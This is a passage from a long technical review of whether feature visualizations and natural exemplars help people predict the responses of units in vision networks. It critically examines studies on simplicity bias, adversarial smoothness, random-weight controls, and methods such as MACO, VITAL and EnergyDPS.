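1. Training reaches only a small part of the space of possible functions.
2. The functions in that part are simple, or change smoothly.
3. If a unit's function is simple or smooth, photographs that resemble its maximum activate it more than photographs that resemble its minimum.
4. Therefore a viewer who goes by resemblance will usually be right.

There is good evidence that trained networks compute unusually simple functions. It is less clear that a simple or smooth function makes a unit easier to read. A smooth function gives similar activations to images with similar pixel values, but people compare what the images show, and two photographs of zebras can differ at nearly every pixel. The exception that Geirhos and colleagues proved for slowly changing functions helps little, because few ordinary units are likely to qualify.

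### A direct test of linearity

Geirhos and colleagues ran a small test of the related idea that units are easier to read when they behave more like linear functions. A unit exactly linear in the pixels would have the same gradient for every image, while the gradient of a less linear unit changes direction as the image changes.

They took 84 units of Inception V1 that people had already judged in the forced-choice task. For each unit, they started from 20 photographs that activated it very strongly and optimized each one for 512 steps to raise the activation further. They measured the angle between the gradients at consecutive steps and averaged it over the 20 photographs. They compared these angles with the human scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how well two rankings agree.

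Units whose gradients turned less over the first few steps had higher human scores (correlation −0.36, p = .001). The correlation weakened as the measure included more of the path. A second measure, how far the path strayed from a straight line between the photograph and the finished visualization, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02, p = .86).

Geirhos and colleagues call this "very preliminary evidence", which seems right. With 84 units, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.16 to −0.53, and a correlation of −0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the rankings. They also looked at many path lengths and highlighted the part of the path where the relationship was strongest, which tends to exaggerate it. The forced-choice task requires people to tell the top of a unit's range from the bottom, but every path began at a photograph near the top, so the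 angles provide little information about the rest of the function.

It isn't clear that the theorems predict this result either. Geirhos and colleagues say they do, because simpler functions should be easier to interpret. But the theorems give no guarantee even for an affine unit with several inputs, whose gradient is constant.

Through most of a network, however, units become easier to read as they become less linear, at least when the reference images are photographs. Units in deeper layers are generally less linear functions of the pixels, because more nonlinear steps separate them from the image. In the study that introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, Zimmermann and colleagues found that, for most types of layer, average scores fell over the first fifth of a network, rose steadily after that and dropped again in the last tenth.

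### Do networks favour simple functions?

Neural networks tend to fit their training data with simple functions, even when they could fit it equally well with complicated ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured it in networks that take seven bits as input and return a 0 or a 1. Such a function gives one answer for each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

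They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each setting produced. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how well its list of outputs could be compressed. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel and functions at each level of complexity turn up about equally often. Choosing uniformly among all functions would almost always give a very complex one.

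This balance depends heavily on how fast the probability falls. If each function's probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), functions with 20 more bits of complexity would together be about 1,000 times as likely, and nearly every network would compute a complex function.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions in some networks by starting them with larger random weights. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the weaker bias made significantly more mistakes when the correct function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was complex. A learner with no bias did no better than chance, because about 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs behaved similarly, although they were too big for the full calculation.

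Good predictions therefore depend on both a network that favours simple functions and data that a simple function can describe. Gradient descent seems to matter less than one might expect. Using the training data and each function's probability under random weights, Mingard and colleagues predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks' functions would be. *Neural Redshift* (2024) also found a bias towards simple functions in networks with random weights, so the architecture must cause at least part of the bias.

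Mingard and colleagues accept that gradient descent may add useful biases and that it probably makes feature learning possible. This exception matters a lot for feature visualization, which is meant to show the features a network has learned.

The simplicity bias isn't always useful. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best activation function for each of more than 20 datasets. An activation function is the nonlinear step that follows each weighted sum, and the usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. They measured a network's complexity by the total rise and fall of its output along straight lines between training examples. More complex networks did better than ReLU networks on tables of data and at predicting numbers, but ReLU was already close to the best for classifying small images.

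This fits the idea that image classification leads to simple functions, but two of the results limit how much that idea can explain. When networks had to predict a digit's value as a number from the same images, more complex functions did better, so the images alone don't determine how simple the function should be. When the search for an activation function didn't start from ReLU, it found wavelets, which rise and fall repeatedly, and these classified the images just as well. A unit with a wavelet activation function can respond less as the pattern its weights match gets stronger in the image, so high accuracy doesn't require units whose activation rises steadily towards a maximum.

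### A simple function can be hard to read

The evidence for simplicity bias mostly concerns a network's final answers. A network could give simple answers overall while its individual units are complicated.

Even a very simple unit can be hard to understand from an image that maximizes its output. For example, a unit that takes black-and-white images with seven pixels might output 1 if the first pixel is white and 0 if it is black. All 64 images with a white first pixel maximize its output, and no single one of them shows which pixel matters.

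Suppose a viewer sees one of these maxima, chosen at random, and has to pick which of two query images activates the unit more. One query has a white first pixel and the other a black one, and the rest of their pixels are random. If she picks the query that shares more pixels with the maximum, and guesses when there is a tie, she will be right 71% of the time. This falls to 56% with 101 pixels and 51% with 10,000. The unit is as simple as before, but chance matches among the other pixels more often outweigh the match on the first.

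Regularities in the photographs can solve this problem even if the unit stays the same. Suppose that in seven-pixel "photographs", each of the other pixels has the same colour as the first one 80% of the time. If the reference image is also a photograph, the viewer's accuracy rises to 95%, even though she still doesn't know which pixel matters. Similarly, someone who thinks a unit responds to a dog's ears when it really responds to the snout will still usually predict its response correctly, because most photographs that show one also show the other.

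If the reference is a synthetic image whose other pixels are leftover noise, her accuracy is only 68%. The regularities in the photographs don't help her, because the synthetic image doesn't share them. This may partly explain why people do better with natural exemplars.

### Would smoother networks be easier to read?

Adversarial training makes a network resist small changes to an image, so its outputs change more slowly around photographs. Another, more specific reason to expect better visualizations from such networks is that activation maximization follows the gradient, and their gradients often look meaningful to people.

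Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel patterns, and we can picture them as a thin surface in a much larger space. Moving along the surface turns one plausible photograph into another, while moving off it adds something that photographs don't contain, such as a fine ripple.

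Let f be one of the network's outputs, and add a small amount of random noise u to a photograph x. The output changes by approximately the gradient times the noise:

f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · u.

If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². If we keep only the part of the noise that points off the surface, it is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. The share of the network's sensitivity that comes from off-surface changes is therefore

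‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖².

This is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. So for very small noise, a network does not respond to off-surface changes exactly when its gradients lie along the surface. For example, if a gradient has a length of 3 along the surface and 4 off it, the off-surface share is 16/25, or 64%. Reducing the 4 to 1 lowers the share to 10%.

Methods that make networks robust don't distinguish between these directions, so it isn't obvious why they would reduce sensitivity off the surface more than along it. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell cats from dogs. Training that penalizes all sensitivity can reduce the off-surface part without making the network less accurate on photographs. They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof.

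Their experiments support it. With little or no smoothness penalty, small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, were more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it. Strengthening the penalty reduced only the off-surface sensitivity at first, but beyond a certain point it also reduced sensitivity along the surface, and accuracy fell sharply. The researchers also assessed the networks' gradients by automatically measuring their visual similarity to an image generator's gradients. This similarity rose with the penalty, peaked and then declined.

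This plausibly explains the ripples in early feature visualizations. If much of an ordinary network's gradient points off the surface, following it for hundreds of steps will build up patterns that no photograph contains. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested people on related synthetic images that change a great deal while a chosen response in the network stays nearly the same. People recognized these images significantly more often when they came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than from a standard one.

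Recognizing an image is different from predicting a unit's response, though. The theory covers a classifier's outputs on photographs, not hidden units or a search that starts from noise. A program, rather than people, assessed whether the gradients looked meaningful. Zimmermann and colleagues' human data include an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so we can check whether people predict its units' responses better.

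Clean gradients can also mislead. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier has gradients only in the parts of an image that carry information about the category. If every dog in the dataset is on a lawn, the grass carries information too, so even a smooth network's visualization might show both the dog and the grass.

### Readability during training

Zimmermann and colleagues tracked readability during training by computing the Machine Interpretability Score of a ResNet-50 after each of 100 epochs, or complete passes through ImageNet. The untrained network already scored above chance, and its units depended heavily on colour. The average score rose to about 93% after one epoch, then declined over the rest of training while the network became more accurate.

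Most of the initial jump came from later layers, and the early layers didn't improve at first. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a network makes its fastest progress by learning simple detectors for colours and shapes, then later replaces them with more complex detectors that are harder for people to interpret. A detector for blue, for example, is useful because blue makes a fish more likely. They inspected photographs for units whose scores had dropped a lot, which matched this explanation, but they present it as a hypothesis.

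Training therefore makes units easier to read than they were in the random network. But this happens early, and most of the training that turns the network into a good classifier makes its units harder to read. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient descent generally tends to produce readable units.

The same pattern appears across 835 fully trained networks, where those that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower average scores. Zimmermann and colleagues give the correlation as −0.5 in the text and −0.54 in the plot, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in scores between networks. The networks also differ in architecture and training data, which could produce this correlation even if accuracy had no effect. The single training run avoids this problem, but its result may not hold for other runs.

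Layer width may matter as well. Wider layers had higher scores, as expected if units in narrow layers have to respond to several unrelated things. The correlation was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers, but it was calculated from the averages of only five groups of layers, and width may be correlated with depth.

Colin and colleagues found no correlation between interpretability and performance in six vision transformers, though with so few networks they could have missed a moderate one. They also studied features from sparse autoencoders, which may recover some of what is hard to read in single units. Features that were active in a small part of the image were easier to read, and so were features from networks whose broad groupings of images matched human judgements.

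### Networks with random weights

An untrained network is a useful control because it has an architecture and receives real data but has learned nothing. If its units were as easy to read as a trained network's, training could not explain why the trained units are readable.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each of 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation based on text that activated the feature. It then received more text with some tokens (words or parts of words) marked, and had to judge from the explanation whether the marked tokens activated the feature.

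The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions did noticeably worse in the smallest ones. A further control gave every occurrence of a token new random numbers as its input, so the same word never had the same input twice. The scores in this control were close to chance.

The regularity may come from the data. Text is full of distinctive words, and a random network passes on some of that structure. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial examples that random layers can preserve sparse structure in their input and may add to it. A feature that activates on a single word is easy to explain, even if the network has learned nothing.

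The other interpretation is that the metric does not detect what training adds. Heap and colleagues found that in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests they were more abstract. In the random models, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The explanation scores did not reflect this difference.

Both interpretations seem partly right. The random-input control shows that the scores depend on consistent structure in the text, and the token counts show that the scores don't capture an important difference between trained and random networks.

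Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, raised a more serious worry, that a scorer could do well on such tests without reading the explanations. In one public collection of test results, a rule that only counted the marked tokens was right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the language models that had read the explanations, although the rule had to be given the number of tokens marked in the incorrect items. But Chen found no sign that the two language models he tested used the count. Heap and colleagues' scores are also unlikely to have come mainly from counting, since counting would probably have worked in their control too, where scores were near chance.

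Training makes a clearer difference in vision. In Passi and colleagues' matching task, people did better than chance for an untrained network but much better for a trained one, and the Machine Interpretability Score rose sharply in the first epoch. The photographs and architecture therefore seem to account for some of people's success, and training for more. However, these studies all used photographs or text to describe the units. Testing people on synthetic visualizations of an untrained network would show how much the usefulness of such visualizations depends on training.

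### Training networks to be readable

The data and the task alone don't determine how readable a network is, because changing the training objective can make a large difference even when accuracy stays the same. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compared two single-layer networks that classified handwritten digits, both with about 92.5% accuracy. The weights of the network trained with the usual objective did not appear interpretable. In the network trained with harmonic loss, the weights for each digit looked like that digit, and weights near the edges of the image were almost exactly zero.

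Harmonic loss scores each category by the distance between the image and the category's weights. The image that fits a category best is therefore a copy of its weights, and other images fit less well the further they are from that copy. Knowing the best-fitting image is enough to rank all possible images for that category. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this kind of built-in structure as a way around their theorems, although so far the example is a tiny network on an easy task.

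Other attempts have had mixed results:

- *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at a time. Its neurons scored 0.866 on an automatic test of verbal explanations, where guessing gives 0.5. This is 43% higher than an ordinary model with the same prediction error, which implies a score of about 0.61 for the ordinary model. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific meaning for each one, such as words for loud sounds.
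- Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained vision transformers with an extra objective that organizes units spatially. Clusters of units became 2.79 times as effective at reproducing the network's behaviour as random sets of the same size, but single neurons did not become less polysemantic.
- *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports the effect of dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. With 40% of neurons switched off, the units of VGG networks became clearer on an automatic measure, while those of ResNets hardly changed.

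Colin and colleagues suggest that training could make networks easier to read without making them less capable if it encouraged features to respond to small areas of the image. They point to DINOv3, a model whose training objective already does this.

A more direct approach is to train networks on the automatic readability score itself. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability* page describes ongoing work of this kind. Zimmermann and colleagues had warned that a network might do very well on their measure while the way it makes decisions remains obscure. In their own training run, the average score was highest when the network had barely begun to learn, which suggests that a network might raise its score by going back to simple colour detectors. Since the score normally uses photographs as reference images, training on it also wouldn't necessarily make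 synthetic visualizations more informative.

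## Do visualizations carry more information than a bare maximum?

The theorems treat a visualization as the exact images that minimize and maximize a unit's activation, but participants in the experiments usually saw several images for each extreme, sometimes including photographs. The program that made the synthetic images also did more than maximize an activation. Any of these differences could have given participants information about a unit that a bare maximum lacks.

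### What a viewer could learn from each addition

Many searches maximize f(x) − λR(x), where f is the unit's activation, R is a penalty for unnatural images and λ sets its strength. At an ordinary peak the gradient of f is zero, so the image gives no clue about which changes matter most to the unit. At the best penalized image x*, the two gradients balance instead:

∇f(x*) = λ∇R(x*).

As long as no pixel has hit its limit, anyone who knows the penalty can calculate the unit's gradient at that image.

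With a penalty on pixel values, a visualization can reveal an affine unit's weights, because the unit's gradient is the same everywhere. Suppose one unit weights its two pixels by 0.9 and 0.1, and another weights them by 0.1 and 0.9. Without a penalty, an all-white image maximizes both. If the search subtracts half the sum of the squared pixel values, it stops at an image whose pixel brightnesses equal the unit's weights. This supports the remark by Geirhos and colleagues that regularization could make affine functions predictable, but the method doesn't extend to deep units, because their gradients change from image to image.

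A penalty also limits how strongly more natural images can activate the unit. Suppose λ = 1 and the visualization has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 6. A photograph with a penalty of 2 can't activate the unit above 6, because the search would then have selected the photograph. But this limit is the same for every photograph with that penalty, so it doesn't help a participant choose between two of them.

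Frequency filters instead reduce the fine detail in the gradient at every step, which steers the search along smooth directions without moving the peaks, as Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) explain in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*. The viewer learns only that the search could reach this peak from noise mostly through coarse changes. That makes a broad peak more likely than a narrow spike, but doesn't prove that the peak is broad.

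Random transformations give better evidence against spikes, because the search then maximizes the average activation over all the altered versions of the image. If activations run from 0 to 1 and this average reaches 0.9, at most a fifth of the altered versions can have an activation below 0.5. The image therefore can't be on a spike so narrow that a small shift would miss it, which rules out the reversed function that would fool every viewer. However, the altered versions are all synthetic too, so a high average doesn't guarantee anything about photographs.

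Showing several images can help a lot if the viewer already knows something about the unit. Suppose again that a unit responds to only one pixel, this time in a black-and-white image of 101 pixels, and that the viewer knows this. A single maximum leaves all 101 pixels as candidates. With nine independent random maxima, she can discard every pixel that varies between them, and on average only about 0.4 of the 100 irrelevant pixels survive by chance. If she also sees nine minima, the relevant pixel must have one colour in all the maxima and the other colour in all the minima. The chance that at least one irrelevant pixel does the same is less than one in a thousand.

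This is consistent with the argument that very different functions can share five or ten maxima. The viewer in this example succeeds because she knows that only one pixel matters. If the unit could compute any function, 18 images would fix its value at only 18 points. The extra images help her choose among the functions she considers plausible, but they don't show whether that list is right.

The images also have to differ, because nine searches that all end at the same pattern provide little more information than one. Olah and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards differences between the images. Whatever the images still have in common is then more likely to matter for the unit's activation, as with the fur texture that remained when the dogs' eyes disappeared. The differences are poor evidence, because the added term rewards the search for producing them.

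Photographs, unlike synthetic images, show how the unit responds to the kind of image that the viewer must judge, which fits the advantage for photographs that Borowski and colleagues found. But a synthetic image can occasionally reveal what a set of photographs has in common. Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe a feature whose most strongly activating dataset images shared no object or texture, while its visualizations consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset images shared that diagonal composition. However, the researchers judged this one feature by eye, and the crowdworkers who saw a mixture of photographs and synthetic images in 2021 did no better than those who saw only one kind.

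### How much of the image comes from the unit?

The additions that make an image readable may also put things into it that the unit doesn't use. Zhou and colleagues make this objection precise. The image that maximizes s(x) − λR(x), where s is the activation, is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(−λR(x)) · exp(s(x)).

The first factor uses the penalty to describe what images look like, and the second favours images that activate the unit. A viewer sees an image shaped by both factors and can't tell which one a given detail came from. For example, if the penalty favours smooth images, smoothness in the result is no evidence that smoothness helps activate the unit.

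They also point out that the most probable image can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but that sequence is extremely unlikely to occur. Likewise, the best image may look unlike nearly all the images that activate the unit strongly.

In one of their experiments, they generated images for one feature of DINOv3 and added a second goal, matching a fixed text prompt. As they gave the prompt more weight, the content changed completely, but the activation stayed between about 16 and 18 in all four images they show. The added constraint could therefore introduce content that had nothing to do with the feature while the activation stayed strong.

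The starting image can also show up in the visualization. Szokalski and Modrzejewski applied feature visualization to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures by removing noise in small steps. When they started from noise, every search in their trials ended in fine ripples, so they started instead from a picture the model had made with the target feature turned up. One feature then produced clear human figures at two stages of the process, but at a third stage it produced plain images that resembled the starting picture.

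A regularized image may not even maximize a unit's activation. Görgün and colleagues compared visualizations of 90 hidden units in ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A standard visualization activated its unit more strongly than one of these photographs only about 31% of the time. In an older result on Inception V1, by contrast, synthetic images activated units about ten times as strongly as photographs. The theorems assume that the search finds the maximum, which may not be true on deeper networks.

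### Fixing the frequencies

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-tested attempt to make visualizations look more natural without adding much content. Earlier researchers had obtained very realistic visualizations by searching only among the outputs of an image generator. Fel and colleagues objected that nobody could then tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

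Their method, MACO, relies on the fact that any image is a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Fel and colleagues found that standard visualizations of a vision transformer had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. They therefore set every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and let the search change only the phases:

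x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed and φ free,

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. They chose phase because earlier experiments had found that people recognize objects mainly by it. At each step the program also adds a little noise and enlarges a random crop, which covers about a quarter of the image on average.

Since all MACO images share the same magnitudes, any difference between the images for two units must come from the phases. Fixing the magnitudes limits how much the constraint can add to an image that didn't come from the unit, but it also limits what the method can find. The faint checkerboard from the earlier example is a very fine wave, and MACO would keep it as faint as it is in an average photograph. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to expose a misleading feature the network has learned.

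In their own measurements, removing the crops and the noise raised the activation of the output units in one vision transformer from about 5 to nearly 12, but made the images less like photographs on two automatic measures.

Fel and colleagues then tested the method on people, using pairs of photographs with different parts covered. They assigned each of 191 participants to one of four conditions: standard visualizations, MACO images, MACO images with a mask that fades out the parts the search changed least, or no visualizations. Everyone judged 19 output units, such as "broccoli" and "peacock", in each of three networks. The researchers excluded 17 participants who scored significantly below chance and analysed the remaining 174.

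They report differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The last column shows what each difference means for someone who would be right 60% of the time without help.

| Reference images | Gain in log-odds over no visualization | Accuracy, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.26 (not significant) | About 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | About 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | About 79% |

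The two versions of MACO beat both the standard images and the control, and didn't differ significantly from each other. Units in the vision transformer were harder to predict than those in the two convolutional networks.

Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks and the standard method does not. The evidence supports the claim about MACO well for these units, but the claim about the standard method is too strong. The standard method's gain of 0.26 is about as large as the gain in the 2021 study, where standard images raised accuracy from 60% to 67% or 68%. If the standard error of the 0.26 estimate is close to the 0.13 of the other comparisons, the true gain could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice as large.

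The choice of units also favours natural-looking images. Someone who recognizes broccoli in the visualization can pick the photograph in which the broccoli is still visible without any further insight into the network. Excluding people who scored below chance is a sensible way to remove those who misunderstood the instructions, but it would also remove anyone the images consistently misled.

The study also shows that results on such a test depend heavily on where the patches go. In a pilot with 42 people, one of the two patches was usually on the background, as in the 2021 design, and the control group got 83% right without seeing any visualization. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved that patch to another object or to a different part of the same one.

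### Newer methods

MACO's advantage over the standard method almost disappeared when Görgün and colleagues compared the two in their test of VITAL. For hidden units, the two methods apparently differed by only two correct answers out of 126. For four output units, participants answered 93% of questions correctly with MACO and 90% with standard images, a difference of one answer if each of the 42 participants answered once per method. VITAL reached 100%, as did an older method that also uses statistics of real images.

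For a hidden unit, VITAL collects 50 small patches of photographs that activate the unit strongly and records the values they produce in each channel of several layers. It then adjusts a synthetic image until the image's values have a similar distribution, rather than maximizing any activation. A pattern that repeats across the whole image would produce too many high values, so the search avoids it.

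This would also copy irrelevant content from the patches. If most of a unit's patches show ears in front of grass, channels for grass will be active too. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each value by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target unit. When they applied this weighting to the output unit for a kind of mushroom, the stem disappeared and only the cap and its colour remained. They describe this as a trade-off because people find the whole mushroom easier to recognize, while the network seems to rely on the cap.

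A VITAL image is partly a summary of photographs, so its good scores don't show that a bare maximum is informative. The results also depend on which photographs are used. When the researchers added 20 photographs of other things to the set for each output unit, the share of visualizations that a separate model could name fell from 67% to 47%. But choosing the patches by group can help with polysemantic units. For one channel that responded to both burritos and dogs' bodies, VITAL produced a separate image of each.

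Zhou and colleagues went further towards realism in 2026 with EnergyDPS, which uses a diffusion model, the same kind of generator as Stable Diffusion, and nudges the image towards a higher activation at each step. It draws samples from a distribution proportional to p(x) · exp(βs(x)) instead of looking for the single best image. Here p is the generator's learned distribution of natural images, s measures the activation, and β sets the strength of the nudge.

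One test compared two visualization methods, EnergyDPS and MACO, on 100 features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had extracted from DINOv3. Four people and two AI models saw four images per feature, without knowing which method had made them, and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a meaning. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO, although both methods' images activated the features about equally. The raters' descriptions also agreed with one another slightly more for EnergyDPS.

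But nobody had to predict anything. A generator trained on photographs will usually produce clear pictures, and raters can agree on a meaning that the feature doesn't have. Zhou and colleagues warn that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the model uses. Szokalski and Modrzejewski didn't test their method on people, and they chose the settings that produced the best-looking images. Of these methods, only MACO has helped people do better than a group that saw no visualizations, and only on output units.

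### Do photographs and visualizations take the same path?

Even a visualization that helps people predict a unit's responses may activate the unit through different earlier activity than natural images do. A cat unit, for example, might respond to a photograph because earlier units have detected paws and whiskers, but to a synthetic image because of some other combination of earlier activity. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately built a network that worked this way, then developed a way to check ordinary networks for the same problem.

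They picked ten categories at random from the last layer of Inception V1 and made ten standard visualizations for each. They ran these through the network, along with photographs that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations at 138 layers and sublayers. For each sampled pair of images, they computed Spearman's rank correlation across all the values in a layer. They used a sample because comparing every possible pair would have taken about 1,800 years.

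At each layer they compared three averages: r_same for two photographs of the same category, r_diff for photographs of different categories, and r_vis for a photograph and a visualization of the same category. They put the result on a common scale:

(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

A value of 1 means that a cat visualization resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and a value of 0 means that it resembles the cat photograph no more than a pizza photograph does. For example, if the correlation were 0.30 between photographs of the same category, 0.20 between photographs of different categories, and 0.21 between the visualization and photographs of its category, the value would be 0.1.

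The values stayed near 0 until roughly the last third of the network, and two other measures of similarity gave similar results. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization might differ from photographs in low-level features such as colour. They object to how little similarity there was in the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects.

To test whether any unfamiliar kind of image would fail, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two baselines with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only categories that are absent from ImageNet. In both datasets, photographs of the same category were still processed much more alike than visualizations and ImageNet photographs were, except in the last few layers. The researchers concluded that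 an ordinary shift in the data can't explain the result, unless the shift from photographs to visualizations is even larger than the shift from ImageNet to NINCO.

The control is weaker than it looks because both photographs in each pair came from the same shifted dataset, whereas the original comparison used two different kinds of image. A closer control would compare photographs of cats with drawings of cats, which people also recognize easily.

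A second problem with reading the result as a difference in paths is that the correlation covers every value in a layer, so it depends on where responses occur as well as which channels respond. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position. A visualization that repeats a whisker pattern all over the image can excite the same channels as a photograph and still have a low correlation with it, because the photograph has whiskers in only one place. The correlation also includes channels that have no influence on the unit, such as the grass channels that VITAL's weighting is meant to remove. The check therefore shows that the overall activity differs, but not how much of the difference lies in the parts that drive the unit.

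Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a realistic visualization of a cow on grass could pass even if the unit responds only to the grass. Natural exemplars pass by definition. The researchers also note that other networks might give different results.

### Is agreement in the late layers enough?

People can't see the activity in a network's layers, so they need a visualization to share something visible with the photographs that activate the unit. Similar activity in late layers doesn't ensure this, since model metamers match a photograph's late-layer activity almost exactly and can still look like noise. People don't need similar activity in early layers either, since they can match a drawing of a cat to a photograph of one even though the colours and textures differ.

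So the check neither explains people's success nor conflicts with it. Agreement in the late layers does show that the network's responses to the visualization and the photographs are related in more than one respect, because the correlation covers whole layers and not just the unit that the search maximized. But this helps a person only if she can see the relation. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the different processing might explain why photographs are better reference images than synthetic ones. It might, but a simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on processing, is that photographs look more like the query images.

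It is also unclear whether the result applies to the hidden units that people judged in most of the experiments. Geirhos and colleagues chose the last layer because they knew what each unit there should respond to. A hidden unit has no category, so testing one would require a different baseline, such as the photographs that activate it most. The similarity might rise only in the layers just before whichever unit the search maximizes, in which case visualizations of a unit halfway through the network would start to resemble photographs much earlier than those in the published check. Or the middle layers might process all synthetic images unusually, which would cast more doubt on visualizations of hidden units. The last-layer data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

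Of the human studies, the one by Fel and colleagues is the most similar to the check, because it used output units. Standard visualizations, the kind that failed the check, gave no significant benefit in that study. This fits the idea that the different processing matters, but the study used different networks from the check, and poor recognizability would explain the result equally well.

A different visualization method might change the result of the check. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a search that starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever excites the chosen feature. The paper reports that the network processes the resulting images along a natural circuit. Starting from a photograph makes this much easier to achieve, and the result explains the response to that photograph instead of summarizing the unit. VITAL images should also do well, since the method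 directly matches activity in earlier layers, but that matching would make a pass weaker evidence that the search had found the unit's usual route.

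## Do the human tests overstate understanding?

Most of the human scores so far come from questions about a unit's most extreme photographs. People might do well on such questions even if they know very little about the unit, and then the other explanations would have less to explain. The best evidence on this is the nine-network study by Zimmermann and colleagues, who repeated their test with harder questions.

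### Nine networks, one easy question

Zimmermann and colleagues studied whether larger and better networks are easier to interpret. Their networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million pictures from the web, and one ResNet-50 was trained adversarially. They tested 767 units in all, including 84 chosen at random from each network. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check.

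With natural exemplars, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people did no better on the more accurate networks or on those whose decisions were more like a person's. With synthetic images, scores even seemed to fall as the networks became more accurate. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about 10 points, the smallest they considered relevant in practice, so it could have missed a small benefit from scale.

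With synthetic images, people scored significantly higher on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, and higher than on any other network except GoogLeNet. Smoother networks therefore seem to produce more useful visualizations, as the theory about their gradients suggests. But natural exemplars were still far more helpful, even for this network. The researchers didn't test synthetic images for the vision transformers, because the published method for making them adds so much noise that it amounts to a random search.

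Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With natural exemplars, confident answers were more often correct for almost every network. With synthetic images, this was true for at most two of the seven networks. So people who relied on synthetic images mostly couldn't tell which of their predictions were right, which is a serious problem outside an experiment, where nobody checks the answers.

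### Harder questions

For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues ranked ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activated it. The top 180 were possible reference images, and the next 20 were query images. They chose the weakly activating images in the same way, starting from the photographs that activated the unit least.

For the harder versions, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the reference images but used less extreme query photographs, taken from the 99th, then the 95th, then the 85th percentile of the unit's activations. They tested two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on web pictures. Accuracy with natural exemplars dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower ones. Accuracy with synthetic images was close to chance at the 99th percentile, and they didn't test those images at lower percentiles. They plot these scores but don't list the percentages.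 On the project's web page, they write that interpretability "breaks down dramatically as the task is made harder".

By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units in this part of the study were the same at every difficulty level. Scores for those 63 fell in much the same way.

The researchers checked whether the harder questions were fair. If a unit's activations formed a large cluster around the middle and a small separate one at the top, the reference images would come from the small cluster and the harder query images from the large one. The unit might respond to something else entirely in the large cluster, so the reference images wouldn't help participants answer. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 random units, and each plot had a single peak that tapered off smoothly. They concluded that the harder query images probably reflected the same kind of behaviour as the extreme ones.

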